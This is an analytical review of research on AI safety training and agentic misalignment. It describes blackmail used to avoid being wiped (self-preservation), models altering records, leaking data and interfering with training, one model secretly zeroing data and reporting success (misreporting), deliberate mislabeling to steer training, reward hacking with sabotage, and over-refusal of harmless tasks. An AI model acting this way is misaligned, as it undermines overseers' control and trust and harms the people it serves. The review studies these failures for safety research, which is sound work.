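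After a prompt change, a model may still recognise harmful requests as well as it did before. The title of *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) suggests this. Discriminability is how well a model's refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and response bias is how readily it refuses overall. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones, and a new prompt lowers these rates to 60% and 3%. The standard measure of discriminability, d′, is about 2.1 in both cases. The model distinguishes the two kinds of request equally well but needs stronger signs of harm before it refuses.

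That would not reduce the harm from the additional 30% of requests, but it suggests that a better prompt could restore many of the refusals without further training. However, the safety instruction in the AFlow workflow recovered only a small part of what the optimization had lost.

An optimizer also makes average refusal rates less informative. A developer might test a model with a dozen ordinary prompts and find that it nearly always refuses. A search that tries hundreds of prompts is more likely to find one with which the model rarely refuses, and it will choose that prompt if it scores best on the task. Customers would then use a system that refuses far less often than the developer measured.

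An optimized prompt changes only the model's inputs, but later training the model on the optimized system's outputs changes its dispositions too. Companies have a reason to do this, since a long prompt adds to the cost of every call and training can build the prompt's effects into the weights. Restoring the old prompt would then not be enough to bring back refusals that the optimized prompt had suppressed.

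## Why chat-based alignment training fell short for Claude 4 agents

In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which AI models handled a fictional company's email and learned that the company was about to replace them. Models from several developers sometimes used blackmail to prevent this. This is an example of agentic misalignment, in which an AI agent acts unethically to preserve itself or protect its goal. The tests were honeypot evaluations, staged scenarios for testing whether a model will take a harmful way to reach its goal when one is available.

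In one version, the model's instructions give it the goal of serving American interests. The emails show that the company's new leadership plans to wipe the model, and that Kyle, who is in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. Models that chose blackmail often acknowledged in their reasoning that using the affair "could be considered blackmail", but then argued that they couldn't serve American interests after a shutdown.

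Incompetence is an unlikely explanation, because the models understood the emails, worked out who could stop the wipe and saw why threatening him was wrong. As with the collections agent, nobody asked for anything harmful, and the temptation came from a fact in the inbox. The Claude 4 models, Anthropic's most advanced at the time, were among those that failed, and their alignment data was almost entirely chat.

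### Three explanations

Anthropic considered three possible causes:

1. Alignment training had accidentally rewarded this kind of behavior.
2. Other training, such as training for skill, had generalized badly.
3. Alignment training had left a gap, and the model fell back on its pretraining prior.

In May 2026, the company concluded that the third was largely responsible. On this account, the model had learned little about how to behave as an agent, so it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story. It then acted like an AI character in such a story, and many of the AIs in its pretraining text came from science fiction.

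The most direct evidence comes from a test that tempted Claude Sonnet 4 to sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a randomly chosen name than when it called the AI Claude. Alignment training seems to have tied good conduct partly to a character named Claude. But the model still misbehaved quite often as Claude, so moving away from that character explains only part of the problem. The collections agent would probably have its own product name, so testing the model as Claude might make the agent look safer than it is.

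The company also found that better alignment data and documents that changed the model's predictions about how AIs behave both reduced misconduct. Further reinforcement learning did not undo these gains, and it improved even a model trained without the data or the documents. This is reasonable evidence against the first explanation, because if alignment training had been rewarding blackmail, more of it should have made the model behave worse.

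The experiment is weaker evidence against the second explanation, that skill training caused the problem. Its reinforcement learning used only environments that target harmlessness, so it did not repeat the skill training. Better data helped, but that doesn't identify the cause either, because such data could fill a gap in alignment training or counteract a bad habit from skill training.

### Training on scenarios like the test

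In their first attempt to reduce misconduct, the researchers generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did not use the unethical option. The average misconduct rate across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%.

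The researchers then had the model write new responses with extra instructions in its system prompt, for example to oppose deception, admit uncertainty and leave final decisions to people. They removed these instructions before training. The AI behaved well in both sets of transcripts, but in the new ones it was more likely to explain its ethical reasons. Training on the best version reduced misconduct to about 3%.

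| Training data | Approximate size | Misconduct on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, AI behaves well | 30M tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, AI also reasons about ethics | 30M tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85M tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas, chat only | 3M tokens | 1% |

However, training on near copies of a test makes the test less informative. Anthropic used such scenarios to train the released models Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but that score did not reflect its behavior in situations far from its training, where it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios.

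### Advice about other people's dilemmas

The most surprising result came from a dataset of ordinary conversations in which a user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the model gave advice. In one example, a power grid's cybersecurity architect asks how much of the network the automated defences should be able to affect without human approval. Claude declines to choose a threshold, explains why the operations team and leadership should decide, and suggests faster approval procedures.

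In these conversations, the model gives advice without facing a dilemma itself or using tools. Yet training on 3 million tokens of this advice improved its conduct as an agent as much as training on 85 million tokens of honeypot scenarios. (Elsewhere in the same account, Anthropic says the advice data reduced misconduct to zero.) The advice-trained model also did better on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behavior.

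The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step of producing the data, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave, and rewrote the response to fit it better. When the researchers skipped this step, the misconduct rate was 19%, barely lower than with no extra training. So more chat data might not have helped the Claude 4 models unless it explained good decisions unusually well.

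This experiment is good evidence that dispositions can carry over from chat to tool use. It goes further than the earlier result in which written refusals reduced harmful tool calls, because in that test the user's request made the harmful purpose explicit. It also somewhat supports Beren Millidge's view that values are easier to learn than abilities, because a model that practised judging other people's choices made better choices itself.

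The conversations resembled the test in subject, though not in form. The process that generated the advice began with a description of the behavior that worried the researchers, a model willing to take extreme action to advance its interests. The conversations are therefore stronger evidence that a disposition can carry over from chat to an agent than that it will cover unfamiliar kinds of wrongdoing.

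The Claude 4 case counts against one version of the shared-weights argument. The models could already manage an inbox and recognise blackmail, but that didn't guarantee that alignment training had shaped how they would use those abilities. The advice experiment supports a narrower version, in which developers don't have to train models on every agent task if the chat data teaches the reasons behind good conduct.

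### Teaching a model about its own character

Anthropic also tried to change the pretraining prior. Its researchers trained base models on invented documents about Claude's constitution, written in the style of blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, and on stories about AIs that behave well. The stories described the AI's reasons and inner life as well as its actions. None of the stories targeted blackmail, and many concerned ordinary difficult conversations. Training on a large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

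The remaining 19% is high, but the rate was falling as the researchers added documents, and the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning. However, the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and this gap persisted even in Opus 4.5. Evidently, a model can know what its character is supposed to think without fully taking on that character.

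*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method on open models. A model spec, like a constitution, describes how a model should behave. The method trains a model on documents that discuss the spec, then fine-tunes it on conversations that follow the spec.

A toy experiment illustrates why the documents might help. Two copies of a small Llama model were first trained on documents that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One set of documents cited affordability and the other cited attachment to America. Both copies then received identical fine-tuning on the preferences themselves. The copy trained on the affordability documents went on to prefer cheaper art and transport, while the other became more pro-American in its political opinions. The same examples can therefore teach different values, depending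 on the reasons a model already associates with them.

For the email-agent tests, Li and colleagues wrote a spec that explained why fear of termination can distort judgment. They fine-tuned the models only on single-turn conversations without tools.

| Model | No added training | Fine-tuning with written reasoning | Spec documents and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
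| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The percentages are average rates of misconduct. The method in the middle column resembles deliberative alignment. Neither the documents alone nor the fine-tuning alone came close to the result of combining them. With enough fine-tuning data, though, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents, so they may mainly reduce the amount of data that model needs.

Explaining the reasons for rules also made them harder to abuse. Qwen2.5 reinterpreted a safety rule to justify harm in 20% of cases when the spec contained only the basic rules, 12% when it added more detailed rules, and 2% when it explained the values behind the rules.

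These results support Anthropic's account, but they are not fully independent, because three of the researchers also worked on *Teaching Claude why*. Results from other groups are less encouraging.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) had proposed that discussion of misaligned AI in training text could be self-fulfilling. In a midtraining experiment, OpenAI used documents from that project to train one model on about 340 million tokens about well-behaved AIs and another on about as many tokens about badly behaved AIs. The first model did better than the second on a blackmail test, but the second did no worse than a model trained without either set. If training on text about badly behaved AIs causes blackmail, the second model should have blackmailed more than the model without such documents. OpenAI suggests that both sets may have helped by making alignment more salient, which could also explain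 part of the benefit of Anthropic's stories.

The two companies' experiments differ in that OpenAI's documents described fictional choices rather than a constitution, and OpenAI gave its models no safety training afterwards. Li and colleagues found that the documents worked best with fine-tuning on good conduct, which OpenAI left out to isolate the documents' effect.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) show how easily later training can override what a model learns from such documents. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about a charter for assigning trading ships fairly, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest. In tests where the charter's choice was not the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they repeated the fine-tuning with 2% of the examples (164) favouring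 the cheaper ship over the charter's choice, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

In chat, both versions of the model endorsed the charter about equally often. A developer could therefore teach a model good principles, weaken them with a few badly chosen examples, and see no change in chat.

The documents were also only partly effective for rules that the fine-tuning never demonstrated. GLM-4.5-Air followed two such rules 53% of the time with the documents and 19% of the time without them. Replacing the documents' worked examples of those rules with descriptions reduced the benefit.

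The shipping task is simple, and the researchers ran most conditions only once. They also note that AI companies may have better methods than the public ones tested. Still, real training data probably contains some conflicting examples, such as tasks that reward an agent for finishing by improper means, which is a reason to be cautious about how well Anthropic's method would work elsewhere.

### Tools that the model never needed

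Anthropic made a simpler change to its reinforcement learning environments. The original environments mostly consisted of a harmful request or jailbreak attempt in chat, with a short system prompt or none. The researchers kept the user's message, added descriptions of tools that were never useful for the task, and wrote more varied system prompts, some of which described circumstances meant to justify the request.

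Anthropic describes the benefit inconsistently. Its summary says that training in these environments "substantially reduced agentic misalignment", but the results section reports a "small but significant" increase in how quickly the model improved on the honeypot tests. The smaller claim is safer because it describes what was measured. The experiment changed the system prompts and the tools at the same time, so the tools may not account for all of the improvement.

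Exposing a model to tool descriptions during training may still help, since their format alone can weaken refusals. This also takes little extra work, because a developer can reuse its existing chat exercises without building working tools.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) had already reported a case in which chat-based safety training was not enough. Researchers at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it in real coding environments. The model learned to cheat and also became misaligned in other ways, such as attempting sabotage. After safety training with standard chat prompts, it behaved well on chat-like tests but remained misaligned in agentic tasks. More varied safety training was one of the remedies that worked.

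The cause here was bad generalization from skill training, the second of Anthropic's three explanations. The experiment shows that this explanation is realistic and that an unsafe agent can pass chat tests. It doesn't show that the same thing happened to Claude 4, because the researchers created the conditions for it on purpose. Baines and colleagues cite a similar case from 2026, in which a version of Claude Opus trained to seek rewards took destructive actions but in chat was indistinguishable from an ordinary model.

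OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) also reports broad effects from alignment training. Reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios improved aligned behavior across dozens of benchmarks, including in domains not used in training. This makes Anthropic's success seem less specific to Claude, although OpenAI, like Anthropic, was describing its own training.

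### New failures in summer 2026

Anthropic has used its new methods on every Claude model released since Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the original agentic misalignment tests. It warns that this score doesn't rule out other harmful behavior.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for such behavior in models from six developers. They wrote new fictional scenarios, had an AI auditor play the people and systems around each agent, and revised the scenarios until they found striking failures. They then ran each model 20 times in three fixed scenarios.

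In the first scenario, a founder who is closing his company asks an agent to help hide a $35,000 payment to himself. The researchers counted how often the agent altered company records that could be evidence against him. In the second, an agent at an AI company objects to a training experiment because it thinks the training would remove a model's ability to withdraw consent. The researchers counted how often the agent interfered without permission.

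| Model | Altered records to hide the payment | Interfered and told the team | Interfered secretly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 20 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0 |
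| Kimi K2.6 | 17 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

In one run, Gemini replaced the experiment's data with zeros, so that the training appeared to succeed but had no effect. It reported success, and it admitted what it had done only when a colleague asked directly.

The Claude models altered records less often than most other models, which suggests that their training helped with something besides blackmail. They interfered with the experiment about as often as other companies' models, but they told the team. They interfered because of an ethical objection, so they did not lack values, but they should have refused to take part and left the decision to people.

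In the third scenario, an agent finds that its company has published a misleading safety result. Seven of the 13 models leaked confidential information themselves, Claude Opus 4.7 in 3 of 20 runs and the other six in one run each. In an earlier version of the scenario, Opus 4.5 tried to email outside auditors. When the system blocked the email, the model gave a hesitant employee evidence and helped her word a question to outside researchers.

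Claude models also let their values influence non-agentic work. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label whether another AI had obeyed its operator. In every transcript, the other AI had refused for ethical reasons, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt said that transcripts with this label would train future models not to refuse, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. When the prompt reversed the consequence, the rate fell to 3.3%.

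Opus 4.8 could clearly apply the label correctly, so the error depended on what it expected the label to do. The error occurred in a single response without tools, so a scaffold can't have caused it. A trained value can carry over to a new task and still cause trouble if the model hasn't also learned the limits of its authority.

These rates are rough. A model with no failures in 20 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to about 16%, using a 95% confidence interval. The researchers also developed each scenario against particular models, so a low rate for another model may only mean that they did not find a version that would make it misbehave. None of the three scenarios has a matching chat test, so the results show that agents misbehave but not how much their dispositions changed when they received tools.

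Much of the evidence about Claude comes from Anthropic, which sells it, designed the training, chose the tests and reported the results. Outsiders can't repeat the work that relies on Anthropic's unreleased data and base models. The summer study involved researchers from other organisations, including the UK's AISI, and its transcripts are public, but two of its five authors work at Anthropic.

Models may also behave well because they recognise a test. When researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of this recognition, its rate of misbehaviour in the original blackmail scenario rose from 0% to about 7%. Sonnet 4.5 had trained on similar scenarios, so it may have learned to recognise them as well as to behave well in them. Repeating the measurement on Opus 4.5, which had no such training, would help show whether teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour avoids this problem.

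## Safety training on agent tasks

A developer can also train a model while it works as an agent, so that it learns to check, ask and decline as well as finish the task. This training can include situations that are rare in chat data, such as a legitimate task in which a dishonest shortcut appears halfway through. The results are encouraging, but nearly all come from the same scaffolds used in training.

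### From trajectories to weights

The procedure usually has four steps:

1. A scaffold gives the model a task and some tools. Researchers often simulate the tools, so that mistakes do no damage.
2. The scaffold records the trajectory, meaning everything the model wrote and every tool result up to the final answer.
3. A judge, often another language model, scores or compares whole trajectories for safety and usefulness.
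4. Training adjusts the weights to make the better trajectories more likely. It ignores the tool results, because the model did not write them.

The judge needs the whole trajectory because steps that each look harmless can add up to fraud.

Training methods differ mainly in where the trajectories come from. Supervised fine-tuning uses good examples that researchers supply. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of trajectories for the same task, which researchers collect in advance, and makes the better one in each pair more likely relative to the worse. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own attempts, typically several at each task.

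Suppose the model forges the finance director's email every time it tries to collect the invoice. Reinforcement learning then has no honest attempt to reward, whereas a preference pair can include an honest attempt by another model. But the pairs stay the same throughout training, so they may not cover a new form of misconduct that the model develops.

### Learning to refuse with tools

In *AgentAlign*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) used supervised fine-tuning. They began with 240 abstract sequences of one to five actions, such as searching the web and then managing files. A language model turned the same sequences into both harmful and harmless requests, so the model being trained could not simply learn that certain tools are a sign of harm. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote refusals for the harmful requests, and Mistral Large carried out the harmless ones with simulated tools. The full training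 set, which also included some existing tool-use data, had 18,749 examples.

The researchers tested three small open models on AgentHarm, whose malicious tasks each have a harmless counterpart:

| Model | Harmful tasks refused, before and after | Harmless tasks refused, before and after | Score on harmless tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 0.0% → 79.5% | 0.0% → 2.8% | 69.1% → 63.3% |
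| Qwen-2.5-7B | 21.6% → 85.8% | 0.0% → 5.7% | 53.4% → 64.2% |
| Functionary-Small | 52.8% → 88.6% | 0.6% → 12.5% | 45.9% → 53.5% |

The training made two of the models better at harmless tasks, probably because it included many worked examples of tool use. When the researchers left out the harmless examples they had generated, Qwen's score on harmless tasks fell to about 35%.

Training also made prompts more effective. Before training, an instruction to refuse harmful requests raised Ministral's refusal rate only from 0.0% to 0.6%. After training, the same instruction raised it from 79.5% to 88.6%. However, the instruction also made the trained model refuse 18.2% of harmless tasks.

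These results show that a developer can teach a model with tools to refuse harmful requests, but not that the model would stop halfway through a legitimate task. Zhang and colleagues' harmful examples pair a harmful request with a refusal, much like ordinary chat training with tools added, but the collections agent's customer never makes a harmful request.

### Caution on legitimate tasks

Plaut trained models to show the kind of caution the collections agent needs. In one ToolEmu task, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, but doesn't give the new dose. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed 1,500 mg and changed the record. After safety training, the model asked the user for the dose.

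To create the training data, Plaut ran 27 models, some of which differed only in numerical precision, on all 144 ToolEmu tasks. Two judge models scored the 3,888 trajectories from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Plaut then paired trajectories whose scores differed by at least 2 points and used the pairs to train Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi-4 with DPO. Each training run used 72 tasks, leaving the other 72 for testing. Plaut tested models trained on one judge's scores with the other judge, so a model could not do well just by learning one judge's quirks.

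Plaut had expected these models to start out safe and become less so when trained only for helpfulness. But the 19 open models in the study started with safety scores of only 1.2 to 1.8 from one judge and 0.9 to 1.4 from the other. GPT-5 scored 2.6 and 2.3. Plaut therefore trained the four models for safety first, then for helpfulness, and measured how much of the safety gain survived:

persistence = (safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training alone) ÷ (safety after safety training alone − safety after helpfulness training alone)

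A value of 1 means that the second stage did not reduce safety at all, and 0 means that the model ended up no safer than if it had only trained for helpfulness. For Llama, with the weaker of two limits on how far training could move the model, the average scores from the two judges give

(2.39 − 1.50) ÷ (2.46 − 1.50) ≈ 0.93

so about 93% of the gain survived. The average across the four models was 84% under both limits, though individual results ranged from 64% to slightly over 100%.

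The table shows average scores across the four models and two judges, calculated from Plaut's published results for the weaker limit:

| Added training | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.48 | 2.21 |
| Safety only | 2.39 | 1.48 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.24 | 1.62 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 2.13 | 1.58 |
| Both at once | 2.13 | 1.67 |

These averages make the 84% figure less reassuring. Helpfulness training alone did not make the original models more helpful on average, and after safety training it restored only a small part of the lost helpfulness. The models may have stayed safe partly because the second stage had little effect on anything. Plaut doubts that the helpfulness training was ineffective in general but has not ruled it out. If a company trains an agent intensively to finish tasks, the agent could lose much more of its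 caution.

Safety and helpfulness also moved in opposite directions. Across all the training configurations, a linear fit between the two changes explained 77% of the variation (R² = 0.77). Training for both at once still produced a compromise between them.

An agent can score 3 for both safety and helpfulness on these tasks by looking up the missing facts and then acting safely. GPT-5.1 averaged about 2.4 for safety and 2.5 for helpfulness. The pairs for combined training included good examples of this kind, but far fewer than for either goal alone, which may be why the models did not learn to do both. Zhang and colleagues saw no consistent trade-off between the two, but their models mainly had to refuse malicious requests, which doesn't require extra caution on harmless ones.

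ToolEmu's scoring rules also limit what an agent can learn from this training. A risky tool call usually counts as safe if it fails. If a mail filter blocked the collections agent's forged email, the run could receive a good safety score, and training on that score would not discourage the agent from trying again.

### Refusal as an action

In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, researchers at Microsoft changed both the scaffold and the weights. Their method, MOSAIC, has the model write a plan, optionally write a safety check, and then call a tool, answer or refuse. The model refuses by calling a tool that ends the run and records a reason.

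For each training task, the model makes four attempts, and a judge compares every pair. An attempt gets 1 point for each comparison it wins and half a point for each tie. In one example, a user wanted a summary of research on sound therapy. The attempt that found and read a relevant file earned 2.5 points, an immediate refusal earned 2, and two answers from memory earned 1 and 0.5.

Comparing attempts helps the judge rank refusing a harmful task at once above giving up after several harmful steps. Qwen2.5-7B refused 87% of AgentHarm's harmful tasks after training with the pairwise method, compared with 79% when the researchers scored each attempt separately. But the judge mistakenly ranked the refusal of the sound-therapy request second, even though the request was harmless and the judge is instructed that agents should not refuse harmless tasks. Reinforcement learning on many such judgments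 could make a model refuse too readily.

The main results combine two comparisons. GPT-4o and GPT-5 received the scaffold without training. Even the untrained versions of the three open models wrote safety checks, so these models seem to have had the scaffold from the start, and their results mainly show what training added. The harm score in the table measures how much of the harmful tasks the agent carried out, on a scale from 0 to 1.

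| Model | What changed | Harmful tasks refused | Harm score | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Scaffold | 0% → 92% | 0.31 → 0.07 | 0% → 19% |
| GPT-5 | Scaffold | 0% → 91% | 0.11 → 0.06 | 0% → 24% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Training | 74% → 87% | 0.18 → 0.09 | 13% → 15% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Training | 86% → 89% | 0.09 → 0.08 | 13% → 23% |
| Phi-4 | Training | 94% → 88% | 0.06 → 0.09 | 43% → 19% |

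Training clearly made Qwen2.5 safer but had little effect on how Qwen3 handled harmful tasks. Phi-4 became less likely to refuse harmless tasks, but it also refused somewhat fewer harmful ones.

The initial refusal rates of 0% for GPT-4o and GPT-5 are doubtful. Neither model had a refusal tool in that condition, and it is unclear from the paper whether a plain-text refusal would have counted. GPT-5 scored 0.68 on the harmless tasks but only 0.11 on harmful ones of similar difficulty. A model that never refused should have scored much higher on the harmful tasks, so GPT-5 was probably refusing or holding back in ways the researchers did not count. Zhang and colleagues found that even the smaller GPT-4o-mini refused 18.2% of AgentHarm's harmful tasks. The fall in GPT-5's harm score from 0.11 to 0.06 is a better measure of how much the scaffold helped than the rise in the refusal rate from 0%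 to 91%.

The scaffold probably still matters a lot. Untrained Qwen2.5-7B refused 74% of harmful tasks in this study but only 21.6% in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Those tests had no refusal tool, though the two studies also used different judges. When the Microsoft researchers trained Qwen2.5 without the separate safety check, it refused 59%, less than the untrained model did with the check.

However, refusals do not always depend on the written check. After training, Qwen3 used the check in only 0.1% of its turns and still refused 89% of the harmful tasks.

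### From training scaffolds to new ones

An agent trained for safety may later face new situations and new scaffolds, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young treat as separate problems. MOSAIC provides evidence about new situations. Its models also improved on a privacy test whose tasks differed from the ones they were trained on. Qwen2.5 leaked sensitive information in 26% of runs instead of 32%, and Phi-4 in 32% instead of 38%.

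But these models seem to have used the same plan-and-check format in the tests as in training. Training may have tied their good behavior to that format, since correct formatting earned up to 2 points of reward, while the judge's comparison earned up to 3. A customer's scaffold might have neither a safety check nor a refusal tool.

Zhang and colleagues tested their trained models with different prompts. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or using a ReAct prompt changed refusal rates on harmful tasks by less than 4 percentage points, although the ReAct prompt raised Functionary's refusal rate on harmless tasks from 12.5% to 19.3%. The stable refusal rates on harmful tasks are mildly encouraging, but a new prompt is a much smaller change than a new set of tools, a long memory or a team of agents.

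Researchers have studied transfer between scaffolds more directly for skill than for safety. In *OpenForgeRL* (2026), a model trained only in the ZeroClaw scaffold gained 3.3 points over the untrained model in OpenClaw and 4.6 in Codex. A model trained on the same tasks in all three scaffolds gained 9.5 and 20.3 points. Training in ZeroClaw alone thus produced about a third of that gain in OpenClaw and a quarter in Codex.

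*Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) found even less transfer. Reinforcement learning in several scaffolds produced modest gains in those scaffolds but no significant improvement over supervised fine-tuning in a held-out scaffold. The results in *Harness-S* (2026) were more positive. Its method kept its lead over other training methods in Claude Code and OpenClaw, although its models scored lower there than in the scaffold they were trained in.

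Training in more varied scaffolds might help. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) warns that training in a single scaffold may tie a model's strategies to the details of that scaffold. Commercial scaffolds are hard to vary in a controlled way because their parts depend on one another, so the company builds many small ones from the same basic loop. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assigns each task to a randomly chosen scaffold and several others that differ from it in as few settings as possible. The model then practises each task under slightly different conditions, while the full set of tasks covers a wide range of scaffolds.

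Both projects aim to improve capability. Nobody appears to have published the equivalent safety experiment, which would train a model to be safe in some scaffolds and test it in unfamiliar ones. The closest result comes from *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), which tested transfer between kinds of task. After safety training on a reporting task, the model committed no violations in 48 attempts at that task. On a resource-allocation task, the safety-trained model crossed a boundary for gain in 27.4% of 62 runs, compared with 45.2% for a model trained only on the work. The safety training helped on the new task but worked much less well than on the original one.

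AI companies also train for safety on agent tasks. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on staged scenarios, and OpenAI trained its long-running model to help it remember instructions. Neither result isolates the effect of moving a model to a new scaffold.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young support training agents in realistic scaffolds but doubt this will be enough, because customers will build many other scaffolds. Such training also takes more computation than chat training, and long, complicated runs are hard to judge. Plaut's experiments on a single benchmark used roughly 400 GPU-days, the equivalent of one graphics processor running for 400 days.

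Existing training methods would suffice for the missing experiment. Researchers could train a model in several scaffolds to ask before it writes in someone else's name, then run the collections task in a scaffold they had left out of training. They would also need to give it harmless tasks in that scaffold and compare it with the untrained model on both kinds of task. If the trained model collected ordinary debts more competently than the untrained one but forged the director's email just as often, its skill would have carried over to the new scaffold without its restraint.
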